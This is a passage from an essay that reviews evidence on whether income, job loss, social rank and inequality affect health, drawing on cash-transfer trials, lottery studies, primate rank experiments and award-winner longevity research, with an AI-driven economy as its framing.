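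Job loss can't easily explain the Norwegian pattern. The difference among men is 2.4 extra deaths per 1,000. In Denmark, a plant closure led to about one extra death for every 90 men over 20 years. At that rate, more than a fifth of the Norwegian men would have had to lose their jobs because their work was more routine, but the share still employed in 2018 was only about two percentage points lower. Routine jobs may be unhealthy in themselves, for instance because they give people little control over their day, as the Whitehall researchers thought.

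Automation can also affect people who keep their jobs. Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), in *Sick of Robots*, found that when Norwegian manufacturers brought in robots, spells of sick leave grew by about 1.7 days on average, and by about five days among manual workers with routine tasks. Muscle and joint problems accounted for much of the increase in that group. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* linked robots to worse mental health among younger and older manufacturing workers but found no significant link in other industries. That fits the American difference between manufacturing and other industries, although Chinese workers outside manufacturing more often said their health was getting worse.

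Research on AI itself is much thinner than the amount of writing about it suggests. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reviews 216 sources on the dangers of AI to workers, published between 2010 and 2025. Job loss was the most common topic, with 120 sources, followed by stress and overwork with 99. But only 89 of the 216 were primary research, and most of those collected data at only one point in time, so they can't show whether AI made workers anxious or anxious workers noticed AI more. The review's counts also don't measure how much harm each danger does.

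*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, 2025) followed the same German workers through surveys from 2000 to 2020 and found no clear damage to the mental health of those in occupations exposed to AI. Their physical health may have improved slightly, perhaps because their jobs had become less strenuous. This is reassuring about the AI of the 2010s, which mostly helped people do their jobs. But the surveys ended before there were chatbots or agents that can do a day's programming unaided, and Germany had little unemployment at the time.

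The harm from losing work may also depend on how many other people are out of work. The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed British men were less unhappy where more of the people around them were also unemployed, presumably because there was less shame in it. If AI put almost everyone out of work, that shame might disappear. In the Danish closures, however, losing a job raised men's risk of death over the next four years by 58% where local unemployment was high and by 19% where it was low. But high unemployment also made it harder to find another job at the old wage, a harm a government could remove by paying people enough.

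## Does more money improve health?

If health depends on what people can obtain, giving people money should make them healthier. Surveys are a poor test of this because of reverse causation and confounding. Experiments and lotteries avoid both problems because chance decides who gets the money.

### Three years of $1,000 a month

The OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study is one of the largest American experiments of its kind. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas, and $50 a month to 2,000 similar adults. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) compared the health of the two groups. Participants were 30 years old on average, and the larger payment was worth about 40% of their household income. More than a quarter had no health insurance, and about as many had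 skipped medical care because of its cost, so there was plenty of room for more money to improve their health.

In one study, unconditional cash transfers helped recipients for about a year. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Health Outcomes*, recipients' stress scores were 3.4% lower than the control group's in the first year, and their mental distress scores were 7.5% lower. They also had less trouble affording food. By the second year their mental health was no better than the control group's, and by the end of the study they were no better able to meet their food needs. Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health at any point, either in people's own ratings or in tests of blood sugar, cholesterol, inflammation, blood pressure and weight.

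An experiment that is too small or imprecise can miss a real effect, so it matters how large an effect the data can rule out. As a benchmark, Miller and colleagues calculated how much healthier people in the $50 group were for each extra $11,400 of annual income, the yearly difference between the two payments. If income caused all of that difference in health, the larger payments should have improved health by the same amount. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

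| Measure of health | Improvement predicted from the gradient | Largest improvement the data allow | Largest share of the gradient that income could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health, self-reported | 0.08 | 0.02 | 24% |
| Mental health | about 0.07 | 0.03 | 44% |
| Clinical tests | 0.02 | 0.01 | 43% |

An improvement of 0.02 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up by less than one place.

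Some of the results are much less precise. Few people die at 30, so the data are compatible with both no effect on deaths and a fall of up to 79%. They also cannot rule out a drop of more than a quarter in the share of people with raised blood pressure. Only 1,206 participants gave blood, most of them after the payments had stopped.

Recipients used more medical care. They made 19% more emergency department visits, had 23% more hospital stays, and spent about $20 more a month on care. Perhaps they could now afford treatment they needed. But they also reported drinking alcohol more often, which could have led to more accidents, though fewer said that drinking interfered with their responsibilities. Economists who forecast the results had expected slightly fewer hospital stays, and they were also too optimistic about most other health outcomes.

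How people used the money may explain why the relief didn't last. A companion paper, which Miller summarises in *New Research*, found that households spent at least $300 more a month, mainly on housing, food and cars. They saved a little more but also borrowed more, so they ended up no wealthier. Someone who had moved to a better flat and bought a car on credit would have had good reason to feel stressed in the third year, when the cash payments were about to end.

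### Smaller American trials

An earlier trial in Stockton, California, looked more promising. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) compared 131 people who received $500 a month for two years from February 2019 with 200 who did not. On a distress scale from 10 to 50, where scores of 20 to 24 suggest a mild mental disorder, the recipients' average fell from 21.3 at the start to 18.4 after a year, while the other group's rose from 20.8 to 21.4. Recipients also reported more energy and less pain.

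West and Castro conclude that a guaranteed income could be a powerful public health measure, but their later results don't justify much confidence in that. The difference in distress was no longer significant in the second year, when the pandemic had begun, and six months after the payments ended they found no differences in health between the groups. By then only about 55% of recipients and 35% of the comparison group were still responding, so the results could be misleading if the people who dropped out were the ones doing badly.

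The gains sometimes last. In a trial among Black women in Georgia, recipients still had less mental distress and better sleep after two years, according to *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026). Contrary to the OpenResearch result, people in Chelsea, Massachusetts, who received $400 a month for most of a year made fewer visits to hospitals and emergency departments, particularly for drug and alcohol problems. Miller and colleagues, who review these trials, also mention one in Los Angeles in which recipients of $1,000 a month reported worse health, but they doubt the finding because so many people did not respond.

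Baby's First Years tests whether money does more for very young children. In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line who had just given birth. They gave 400 of them $333 a month, which raised the average family's income by 18%, and gave the rest $20 a month. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 891 of the families when the children were four. The children whose mothers received $333 were no healthier by their mothers' account and no less likely to be overweight. Their mothers were no less depressed and were slightly more anxious, by 0.12 standard deviations, although the difference in anxiety could be due to chance.

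The payments may have been too small for the mothers to feel a difference in their lives. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* found that the payments reduced poverty during the first three years, but that the mothers did not report significantly less hardship.

The trial's newest result is more encouraging. In September 2026, DUPRI's *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, a Duke University news item, reported that the larger payments caused a small difference in an indicator based on chemical marks that regulate children's genes. The pattern of these marks changes with age, and the difference was in the direction linked to better health in adulthood. However, the indicator does not measure illness. An earlier marker also looked promising at 12 months, when children whose mothers received the larger payments seemed to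 have more of a kind of brain activity associated with learning, but the difference was not significant at age four. The researchers' analysis plan, Baby's First Years' *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), covers follow-ups at ages six and eight, which should show whether the new result matters more than the earlier one.

### Swedish lottery winners

All these trials paid modest sums for a few years, but lotteries let researchers study what happens when people get a large sum and keep it. David Cesarini and colleagues (2016) linked several hundred thousand Swedish lottery players to national records of deaths, hospital stays and prescriptions. They compared players who had the same chance of winning, so luck alone decided who won more. Most prizes were small, but some exceeded a million kronor (roughly $140,000).

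A study of Swedish lottery winners found no evidence that wealth changed their risk of dying or how often they went to hospital. Any effect on deaths over ten years was less than one-sixth as large as the difference between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. Winners may have used slightly fewer drugs for mental health problems. Their children were not clearly healthier, though they may have been less likely to become obese.

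Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini later surveyed more than 3,000 players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes reported higher life satisfaction, by about 0.04 standard deviations for each $100,000, and the effect did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The money improved winners' lives mainly by making them more content with their finances, and it did not make them noticeably healthier.

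Studies of lottery winners in other countries have had mixed results. In Britain, Bénédicte Apouey and Andrew Clark found that winners had better mental health but also smoked and drank more, and rated their general health no higher. Kim and Koh, whom Miller and colleagues cite, found that winning improved people's ratings of their own health.

The Swedish study is the strongest evidence against the idea that more money improves health in a rich country, because it is large, follows people for years and counts deaths. But Swedes already had free healthcare and a secure pension, so the study provides little evidence about how extra wealth would affect people who might lose them.

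### Casino and oil money

A payment from AI profits would probably go to everyone in a community, as casino money does among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. The tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and has since shared part of the profits equally among its members, whether or not they work. In the early years, each adult got an average of about $4,000 a year.

The epidemiologist Jane Costello and colleagues were already following 1,420 children in the area, about a quarter of them American Indian. Before the payments, poor children had more psychiatric symptoms than others. Afterwards, symptoms among children whose families had risen out of poverty fell to the level of children who had never been poor, while those who stayed poor did not improve. Behavioural problems such as defiance and aggression declined, but anxiety and depression did not. The researchers thought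 that parents with more money had more time to supervise their children.

This study is some of the best evidence from a rich country for the resources view, and it suggests that a permanent payment may improve health in ways that a temporary one can't. But the study is small, since the payments lifted only about 14% of the Indian families out of poverty.

But the tribe made these payments in large sums twice a year, and Tim Bruckner and colleagues found that accidental deaths were about 2.6 times as common as expected in the months when big payments arrived. The tribe is small, so this estimate rests on few deaths. But William Evans and Timothy Moore found that deaths in Alaska also rose just after the state paid its annual dividend, as they did among other Americans after paydays and benefit payments.

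Alaska has paid nearly every resident a share of its oil wealth since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. *Self-reported cannabis use following cash transfer* (Martins, 2026) describes how such a payment could reduce drug use by relieving money worries or increase it by giving people more to spend. Other researchers have found signs of both harm and benefit. Police in Anchorage dealt with 14% more incidents involving alcohol or drugs on the day after the payment. But an extra $1,000 was associated with babies being about 18 grams heavier at birth, and other research linked the payments to less childhood obesity.

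Because almost every Alaskan gets the dividend, researchers have to rely on changes in its size or timing, or compare Alaska with other states. They can detect a few days of harm much more easily than a slow improvement in health over 40 years. The accidents are a reason to avoid large lump sums, but they don't show that the dividend makes Alaskans less healthy overall.

### Cash in poor countries

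In poor countries the results are very different. Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues (2025) studied a programme in rural Kenya that gave more than 10,000 poor households a single payment of about $1,000, roughly three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. The charity GiveDirectly chose by lot which of 653 villages would get the money first. The researchers collected records of more than 100,000 births. In households that got the money, 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday, and 45% fewer children died before age five.

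The payments mattered most when they arrived around the time of a birth and the family lived near a clinic or hospital with a doctor. Hospital births rose by 45%, women worked about half as much in the months just before and after giving birth, and children were better fed, all of which may help explain why deaths fell. Most of the lives saved were in the poorest households. Once the money had gone, death rates returned to about their earlier level.

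Cash has also improved health outside Kenya. Miller and colleagues cite a trial in Rwanda in which cash reduced child deaths, and one in Malawi in which teenage girls who received payments were less likely to have HIV. Aaron Richterman and colleagues (2023) compared 37 low- and middle-income countries, 16 of which introduced large cash programmes between 2000 and 2019. Deaths fell by about 20% among women and 8% among children under five, though governments that introduce cash programmes may also be making other changes that reduce deaths.

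The gains outside mortality are more modest. A meta-analysis of 72 cash programmes in poorer countries found improvements in ten of thirteen outcomes, including food security, mental well-being and children's height for their age, as Knight (2026) reports in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*. The typical payment, only $29 a month, improved well-being by 0.1 standard deviations and food security by 0.2. Both effects are well above the largest mental health effect consistent with the OpenResearch data on payments of $1,000 a month.

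Some health benefits of cash payments may last after the payments end. A South African trial paid 300 rand a month to teenage girls and the adults who looked after them. Older people in the households that received the money had slower memory decline up to seven years after the payments ended, according to HeraldLIVE's *Study shows cash grants help people live longer* (2024).

### Why did money do so little in rich countries?

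The simplest explanation is diminishing returns, the pattern behind the Preston curve. A Kenyan mother who gets $1,000 can pay for a hospital birth that saves her baby's life. An American mother can usually get to a hospital anyway, and money does less to change the things that might lengthen her life, such as whether she has ever smoked. If this is right, a big rise in income from AI would save many lives in poor countries, provided the money reached them and there were clinics to spend it on. It would improve health only slightly in rich countries.

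But diminishing returns can't be the whole explanation. Among the people in the OpenResearch study who got only $50, those with higher incomes were healthier. If more income didn't improve their health because they already had what they needed, that difference shouldn't exist, unless something other than current income caused it.

The trials may have ended too soon to show a benefit, because heart disease and cancer take decades to develop. Someone who eats better and worries less at 30 might see the benefit at 60. The extra dental and medical care that recipients used could also improve their health later. The Swedish study weakens this argument, since ten years is long enough for many older winners to have died, but the argument could still hold for people who become richer when young. If so, AI-driven abundance would improve health slowly, and a government that judged a dividend by its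 first few years would give up on it too early.

The payments may also have been too small to improve health. Participants received $1,000 a month for only three years. A 30-year-old who spread the extra $34,200 over the next 45 years would have $760 a year, or about 2.5% of the average participant's household income. The gradient mostly reflects differences in income that last for much of a lifetime. This mismatch seriously weakens the trial as a guide to the effects of a permanent dividend. It also makes the benchmark in the table too demanding, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge.

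If extra income has diminishing returns for health, the first few hundred dollars a month should do the most good, and each dollar after that should do less. A larger payment could then succeed where a small one failed only if it passed some threshold, which might be the cost of better housing. OpenResearch recipients were about four percentage points more likely to move to a new neighbourhood, but their new neighbourhoods were not measurably better in most respects. Someone whose income had permanently tripled could leave a damp flat beside a motorway. No experiment has tested an increase anywhere near that size, so all these trials are a weak guide to the effects of a tenfold rise.

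Money may also matter mainly in childhood. The strongest American evidence comes from a programme that began in 1911 and paid pensions to poor mothers, most of them widows. Anna Aizer and colleagues found that the sons of women who got the pension lived about a year longer than the sons of women who applied and were turned down. It took some 80 years to learn this, which suggests that it is too early to dismiss Baby's First Years. However, these children grew up when the United States was much poorer, so the result also fits diminishing returns. Modern studies of young children have mixed results. The UK government's *Costs of child poverty*, a review of causal studies, reports that extra income improved children's cognitive development in 5 of 12 studies. If money matters mainly in childhood, children born after an AI boom would gain most, and adults who grew up poor would stay less healthy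 even if they became rich.

The remaining explanation is that the gradient mostly has causes other than money. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that the gap in chronic disease between richer and poorer people grows as they age, and that about 40% of this growth arises because sick people move into worse-paid jobs. Education and rank may account for some of the rest. Miller and colleagues also suggest that earned income brings self-respect that a gift doesn't, which is close to the work view. If the gradient does mostly have other causes, even a huge dividend would leave most of it in place, and a widening income gap need not widen the gap in health.

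These explanations can all be partly true. I think the contrast between Kenya and Illinois is strong enough evidence for diminishing returns to include them. The best reason not to treat the American results as conclusive is that the payments lasted only a short time.

Governments can also give people resources other than money, such as health insurance. Miller and colleagues calculate that, for each dollar the government spends, Medicaid pays for nearly 14 times as much extra medical care as the cash did. Insurance has also reduced deaths. When the US tax authority wrote to people who had paid a penalty for being uninsured, more of them got insurance, and Jacob Goldin and colleagues found about one fewer death over two years for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 who were sent a letter. So the null results are stronger evidence against cash as a way to improve the health of young American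 adults than against the resources view, which doesn't depend on all resources being equally good for health.

None of these experiments took money away from anyone. People who lose income may have to give up a home, a car or their insurance, and those losses could do more harm than an equal gain does good. Research on disability benefits comes closest to testing this, because the recipients are often ill and have little else to live on. Alexander Gelber and colleagues found that recipients who got higher payments were less likely to die, but another study, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that extra cash raised the death rate for some recipients and lowered it for others. Even if an AI boom that gave poor Americans an extra $1,000 a month did little for their health, losing that much could still do a great deal of damage.

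## Does a change in rank alone change health?

Cash experiments test the resources view because they change what people can obtain. Testing the rank view requires changing social standing without changing food, housing or medical care. Researchers can't assign people to high or low rank for years, but they have done this with monkeys.

### Experiments that set a monkey's rank

Female rhesus macaques form stable hierarchies, and in captivity the females who join a new group first usually rank highest. Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2016) used this to influence the ranks of 45 females. They formed nine groups of five, adding one animal at a time, and kept each group together for about a year. Rank made no difference to the animals' access to food or medical care, but low-ranking females suffered more harassment and took part in less grooming, which is how macaques bond.

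The researchers then measured gene activity in five types of immune cell. Rank affected the activity of 1,676 genes in natural killer cells, which destroy infected cells, and 284 in helper T cells, which coordinate the immune response. It had little or no effect in the other three types. In low-ranking females, the pattern in natural killer cells pointed to more inflammation. Their blood also had a stronger inflammatory response to a bacterial molecule, while the response in high-ranking females' blood was more antiviral.

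After a year, the researchers put females of the same or similar rank together, so most had to take a new position. Scientific American's *Who's Top Monkey?* quotes one of the researchers, Jenny Tung, comparing this to a group made up entirely of chief executives, some of whom would fall to the bottom. A female's new rank was unrelated to her old one, and her natural killer cells and helper T cells largely adjusted to it. High rank shifted activity in the same direction as before the move for 80% of the affected genes in natural killer cells and 69% in helper T cells, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

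This is the best evidence that low rank can affect the body when resources are equal. But it concerns gene activity rather than illness, and a caged macaque can't get away from the animals that threaten her. Grooming may also matter more than harassment. Differences in grooming helped explain the effect of rank on a third of the affected genes in natural killer cells, compared with only 8% for harassment. A person with a low income may still get similar social contact from close friends.

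A newer experiment comes closer to measuring health. In *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026) set the ranks of 47 females in the same way and vaccinated them against flu. Antibodies rose about 1.5 times as much in the top quarter by rank as in the bottom quarter. Higher-ranked females' antibodies also blocked the virus better, but that difference could have been due to chance. A year later, the researchers shuffled the ranks and gave a second dose. The response depended on a female's rank at her first dose, and her current rank had no significant effect. With only 37 females left in this analysis, the study could have missed a modest effect of current rank. But if low rank can have lasting effects on the immune system, studies of people who rise later in life may underestimate its harm.

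Another macaque study, *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers*, followed 27 females from infancy to adulthood and found no difference in resting cortisol by rank. This fits less well with the idea that low rank keeps stress hormones high. Low-ranking females did, however, have a stronger inflammatory response when their immune cells were exposed to a bacterial molecule.

The nearest human equivalent is a study by the psychologist Sheldon Cohen and colleagues, who gave 193 healthy volunteers a cold or flu virus. People who had placed themselves lower on a drawing of a social ladder were more likely to fall ill, even after the researchers adjusted for income and education. Everyone got the virus, so differences in exposure can't explain the result. But the researchers did not assign rank at random, and people who felt run down may have placed themselves lower.

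### Stress at the top

In the wild, high rank can be a burden. *Life at the Top* (Gesquiere et al., 2011) measured stress hormones in the droppings of 125 male baboons in Kenya over nine years. Levels generally rose as rank fell, but alphas, the top males in each group, had higher levels than the males ranked second to eighth and about the same levels as those ranked ninth to fourteenth. Duke University's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025) describes a later study of 204 males, which found levels 6% higher in alphas than in other males. The cause seemed to be guarding mates rather than fighting. Alphas follow fertile females for days to keep rivals away, and often have to abandon their food when a female moves on.

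High rank may also age male baboons faster. *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons* (Anderson, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) estimated the baboons' ages from chemical marks on their DNA. Alphas looked about 11 months older than they were. The researchers sampled 14 males twice, and these males tended to look older for their age when they held a higher rank, so which males become alphas doesn't fully explain the difference.

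High rank may shorten male baboons' lives, but the evidence is uncertain. In *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons*, Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues (2020) studied 542 adults over 35 years. Among males, a rank one standard deviation higher went with a 13% higher risk of death, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Among females, rank made no difference. Friendship was more strongly linked to survival than rank was. Males with stronger bonds to females had a 28% lower risk of death, and females with stronger bonds to other females had a 37% lower risk.

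Findings from other species are also mixed. *The costs of dominance*, a study of chimpanzees, lists some animals in which high rank goes with weaker immune defences and others in which it goes with stronger ones. The difference may depend partly on how secure a high rank is. Female macaques normally inherit their rank from their mothers, while males compete for theirs. *Decoupling social status and status certainty effects on health in macaques* found raised levels of an inflammatory protein in high-ranking males whose position was uncertain, but not in females.

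How those at the top treat everyone else also matters. In the 1980s, tuberculosis from a tourist lodge's rubbish pit killed the more aggressive males in one Kenyan baboon troop. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) found that the troop was still unusually peaceful a decade later, even though all the adult males had joined since the outbreak. The troop still had a stable hierarchy, but high-ranking males seldom harassed those far below them. Low-ranking males had had higher stress hormone levels than the others before the outbreak, but this difference had disappeared. The evidence comes from only one troop, with ten males in the later period, but it suggests that low rank does much less harm when those above don't use their power.

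### Oscars and Nobel Prizes

Prizes can raise people's status suddenly, and the losers are often almost as successful as the winners. In 2001 the medical researchers Donald Redelmeier and Sheldon Singh reported that actors who won an Academy Award lived 3.9 years longer than co-stars who were never nominated. Few of these actors can have been poor, so the finding seemed to strongly support the rank view.

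Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley (2006) showed in *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?* that the comparison between winners and other actors was unfair. Most of the original analyses counted winners as winners from the start, but an actor has to live long enough to win. George Burns won at 80, while Richard Burton, who was nominated seven times and never won, died at 58. These analyses counted Burns's first 80 years as years lived as a winner. This error is called immortal time bias, and the statistician William Farr described it in 1843. For example, bishops outlive curates partly because a curate who dies young never becomes a bishop.

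To see how much the error mattered, Sylvestre and colleagues used a computer to assign imaginary Oscars at random. Under the faulty method, the imaginary winners appeared to live 1.7 years longer than co-stars who were never nominated. When the researchers counted real performers as winners only after they had won, most of the real winners' advantage disappeared.

In *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses* (2022), Redelmeier and Singh repeated their study with almost 20 more years of data. They also counted performers as winners only after the win, but found a larger advantage than before. The table gives the extra years of life for winners, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

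| Winners compared with | Original study, 2001 | Reanalysis, 2006 | Update, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees who never won | 3.6 | 1.0 (−0.2 to 2.0) | 4.9 (1.9 to 8.3) |
| Co-stars who were never nominated | 3.9 | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.6) | 5.1 (3.0 to 7.2) |

The last two columns conflict less than they seem to. The 2006 figures count only years lived up to 2001, so they leave out any later gain among winners who were still alive. Death rates were 15% lower among winners than among co-stars in the reanalysis and about 29% lower in the update, and the margins of error overlap.

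Even if the larger figure is right, it may not be due to rank. An Oscar brings better-paid roles and a staff with an interest in keeping the star healthy. The nominees are also a problem for the rank view. A nomination is a great honour in itself, yet losing nominees had a life expectancy of 76.4 years, almost the same as the 76.2 of co-stars who were never nominated. And Redelmeier and Singh found in another study that screenwriters who won an Oscar lived almost four years less than those who were only nominated, according to The New York Sun's *An Academy Award a Day…*

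Matthew Rablen and Andrew Oswald made a similar comparison among 524 men nominated for the Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry between 1901 and 1950, of whom 135 won. After correcting for winners having to live long enough to win, they estimated that the prize added between one and two years of life. The value of the prize money varied over the period and did not seem to affect how long winners lived, which points to status as the cause. But the sample is small, and a winner also got a secure post and a well-funded laboratory. The committee may also have favored scientists who were still vigorous.

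### Elections and promotions

Very close elections are decided partly by luck, so narrow losers are a good comparison group for narrow winners. Mark Borgschulte and Jacob Vogler found that American governors and other politicians who narrowly won office lived over a year longer than those who narrowly lost. Another study, of candidates for governor, put the gain at five to ten years, about as much as people gain by never smoking. The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks that figure is far too large to believe and comes from fitting curves to noisy data.

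National leaders seem to die earlier than the candidates they defeat. Andrew Olenski and colleagues found that elected heads of government in 17 countries lived 2.7 fewer years after their last election than the runners-up did, after adjusting for age and sex. Many of these elections were not close, so the winners and losers may have differed to begin with. Office also changes a person's income, working hours and medical care, so none of these studies isolates the effect of rank.

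Promotions affect far more people. Christopher Boyce and Andrew Oswald used annual surveys of the same British workers and found no improvement in health after a promotion. Healthy workers were more likely to be promoted, and in the private sector promoted workers became more strained. David Johnston and Wang-Sheng Lee found that promoted Australians had more control over their work and higher pay, but worse mental health two years later. These results agree with Case and Paxson's finding that civil servants' grades did not affect their later health.

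But all three studies relied on people's own reports of their health. Michael Anderson and Michael Marmot looked at heart disease among British civil servants. They used differences in promotion rates between departments, which an individual's health could hardly have influenced. They estimated that a promotion cut the chance of developing heart disease over 15 years by between 2.6 and 12.8 percentage points. The range is wide, and the method assumes that departments with many promotions weren't healthier places to work for other reasons. A promotion also brings more money, so the effect may not come from rank alone. Even so, the estimate is a good reason not to treat the surveys as conclusive.

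Overall, the human studies give only a little support to the view that rank itself affects health. A rise in status sometimes seems to lengthen life and sometimes to shorten it, and the results depend on what else comes with the higher position.

### Measuring how far people fall short of others

Instead of waiting for someone's rank to change, researchers can measure how far each person's income falls short of the incomes of similar people. The usual measure is the Yitzhaki index. For a person *i* in a comparison group of *N* people, it is

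shortfall of *i* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*y<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)

where *y* is income and the sum covers everyone *j* in the group who has more than *i*. Suppose five men have incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The second man's shortfall is (10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000)/5, or $12,000. If the richest man's income rises by $1 million, the second man's shortfall jumps to $212,000, although his own income and his place in the order are the same as before. The index therefore fits the version of the rank view in which distance matters, which is the version that predicts harm from AI-driven inequality.

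*Relative deprivation and mortality* (Åberg Yngwe, Kondo and colleagues, 2012) calculated this shortfall for the Swedish population aged 25 to 64 in 1990. About 4.2 million of the 4.7 million people had usable records, and the study tracked deaths for up to 16 years. It compared people with others in the same type of region, age group or occupation, or with others who matched on all three. After adjusting for income, occupation, age and marital status, men in the quarter with the largest shortfalls died at a rate 67% to 75% higher than men in the quarter with the smallest. Among women, the difference was at most 16%, and in one comparison it disappeared.

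Among the poorest quarter of men, a larger shortfall was not associated with a higher risk of death. In the second-poorest quarter, each extra 10,000 kronor of shortfall was associated with a 24% to 36% higher risk. Åberg Yngwe and colleagues suggest that comparisons with others matter more once people have met their basic needs. If so, rank would matter more to health as AI made basic goods abundant.

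The trouble is that a person's shortfall depends on their income, so the two are very hard to separate. Let *h* be a person's health, *y* their income and *r* the typical income in their comparison group. Suppose each unit of income improves health by *a*, and each unit by which the person falls short of the group harms it by *b*:

*h* = *ay* − *b*(*r* − *y*) = (*a* + *b*)*y* − *br*

People with the same comparison group all have the same *r*. From their data, researchers can estimate only the sum of *a* and *b*, so they can't tell whether a poorer man is less healthy because he can obtain less or because he has less than the others. To separate the two, they have to compare people with the same income but different comparison groups. In the Swedish study, the regional groups were just big cities, large towns and everywhere else, which differ in air, jobs and hospitals as well as in neighbours'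 incomes.

Another problem is that the Yitzhaki index falls quickly as income rises among the poor and slowly among the rich. The risk of death follows much the same pattern, because extra income improves health less as people get richer. If an analysis assumes that every extra krona has the same effect on health, the index may appear to explain differences in mortality that are due to income itself. The reported correlation between income and shortfall was only moderate, at about −0.45 to −0.50, but a correlation measures how well a straight line fits. Within a single comparison group, a man's shortfall can be calculated exactly from his income.

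Reverse causation may also explain part of the Swedish result. Results from other countries are mixed. Åberg Yngwe and colleagues cite American and Japanese research that found a link between shortfall and health, and two British studies that did not.

### Which ladder matters in an AI economy

A macaque in a group of five can compare herself only with the other four, but people can compare themselves with colleagues, neighbours, old classmates or strangers online. The Swedish researchers had to guess which of these comparisons mattered. Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik reported that colleagues were the most common answer when a European survey asked people whose income they compared with their own. David Card and colleagues told some employees of the University of California about a website that listed everyone's pay. Those who earned less than most colleagues in similar jobs became less satisfied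 and keener to leave, while those who earned more were no happier. If AI took over most jobs, many people would no longer have colleagues to compare themselves with.

People might compare themselves with their neighbours. The Dutch Postcode Lottery gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postcode, so neighbours who didn't play fall in relative position while their own income stays the same. Peter Kuhn and colleagues found that these neighbours were more likely to buy a car, but found no sign that they were less happy. However, the prizes were modest, and one neighbour's luck may be easier to accept than a permanent class of owners.

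Making incomes easier to see can also change how people feel about them. In 2001, Norwegian newspapers put the country's tax records online, so anyone could look up what a friend or neighbour earned. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%. He measured happiness, not health, and many of the searches were for people's own acquaintances, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of distant billionaires.

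The size of people's income shortfall depends on whom they compare themselves with. Suppose that in a country of 1,000 people, ten owners have incomes of $10 million and the other 990 people each live on a dividend of $50,000. If people compare themselves with the whole country, each of the 990 has an average shortfall of $99,500, about twice their income. If they compare themselves only with neighbours who live on the same dividend, their shortfall is zero. Nearly everyone would have the same standing as the people around them, with almost none of the ranking by grade that placed Whitehall clerks below executives.

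In practice, incomes among the 990 would not be exactly equal, and if they were close together, an extra $500 might move a person past hundreds of others. If position alone damaged health, narrowing the gaps among the 990 would do no good. But a macaque's rank determines who can threaten her, and an extra $500 gives a neighbour no such power. The animal studies give more reason to worry about the power of the ten owners, particularly if they could cut off the dividend or decide who deserves it.

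People also belong to several groups at once. Gesquiere, quoted by Duke University, points out that someone with a low position at the office may be a top player on the pickleball court. Willemyns expects such separate rankings to multiply, and some evidence suggests that they matter to people. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that the respect people had in their own circles, such as a student club or a business school class, predicted their well-being better than their income or family background did. When business students' standing among their peers changed after graduation, their well-being changed with it. Nobody has shown that high rank in one group protects the heart or the immune system from the effects of low rank in another. Any such protection would be weaker if the owners of AI could also buy the top places in other groups, as rich people already do when they buy a football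 club.

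## Are people with the same income less healthy in more unequal places?

If inequality harms everyone in a society, a bus driver earning $50,000 should be less healthy in a city of mansions and slums than in one where most people earn about the same. Multilevel studies look for this difference between people with the same income. They don't have to identify its cause, because envy, mistrust and neglected hospitals would all affect the results if they were worse in the more unequal places.

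### The estimates have shrunk

Early studies compared whole areas and suggested that inequality did enormous harm. In 1998 John Lynch and colleagues estimated that income inequality killed about as many Americans a year as lung cancer, diabetes, car crashes, HIV, suicide and murder combined, according to *Income inequality and health: lessons from a refugee residential assignment program* (Grönqvist, Johansson and Niknami, 2012). But comparisons of areas mix any direct harm from inequality with the effect of diminishing returns, in which extra income improves a poor person's health more than a rich person's. Lynch's own 2004 review found little support for a general effect of inequality on health.

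In 2009 Naoki Kondo and colleagues combined 28 multilevel studies, which avoid much of this problem. Kondo (2012), in *Socioeconomic Disparities and Health*, calls the effect they found modest. If inequality caused it, though, it would mean more than a million extra deaths a year in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2024 meta-analysis by Shimonovich and colleagues included almost twice as many studies and found a link between inequality and deaths that was only about a quarter as strong.

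| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Studies | Relative risk or odds for each 0.05 rise in the Gini coefficient (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kondo and colleagues, 2009 | Death | 9 | 1.08 (1.06–1.10) |
| Shimonovich and colleagues, 2024 | Death | 14 | 1.02 (1.00–1.04) |
| Kondo and colleagues, 2009 | Poor self-rated health | 19 | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) |
| Shimonovich and colleagues, 2024 | Poor self-rated health | 38 | 1.06 (1.03–1.08) |

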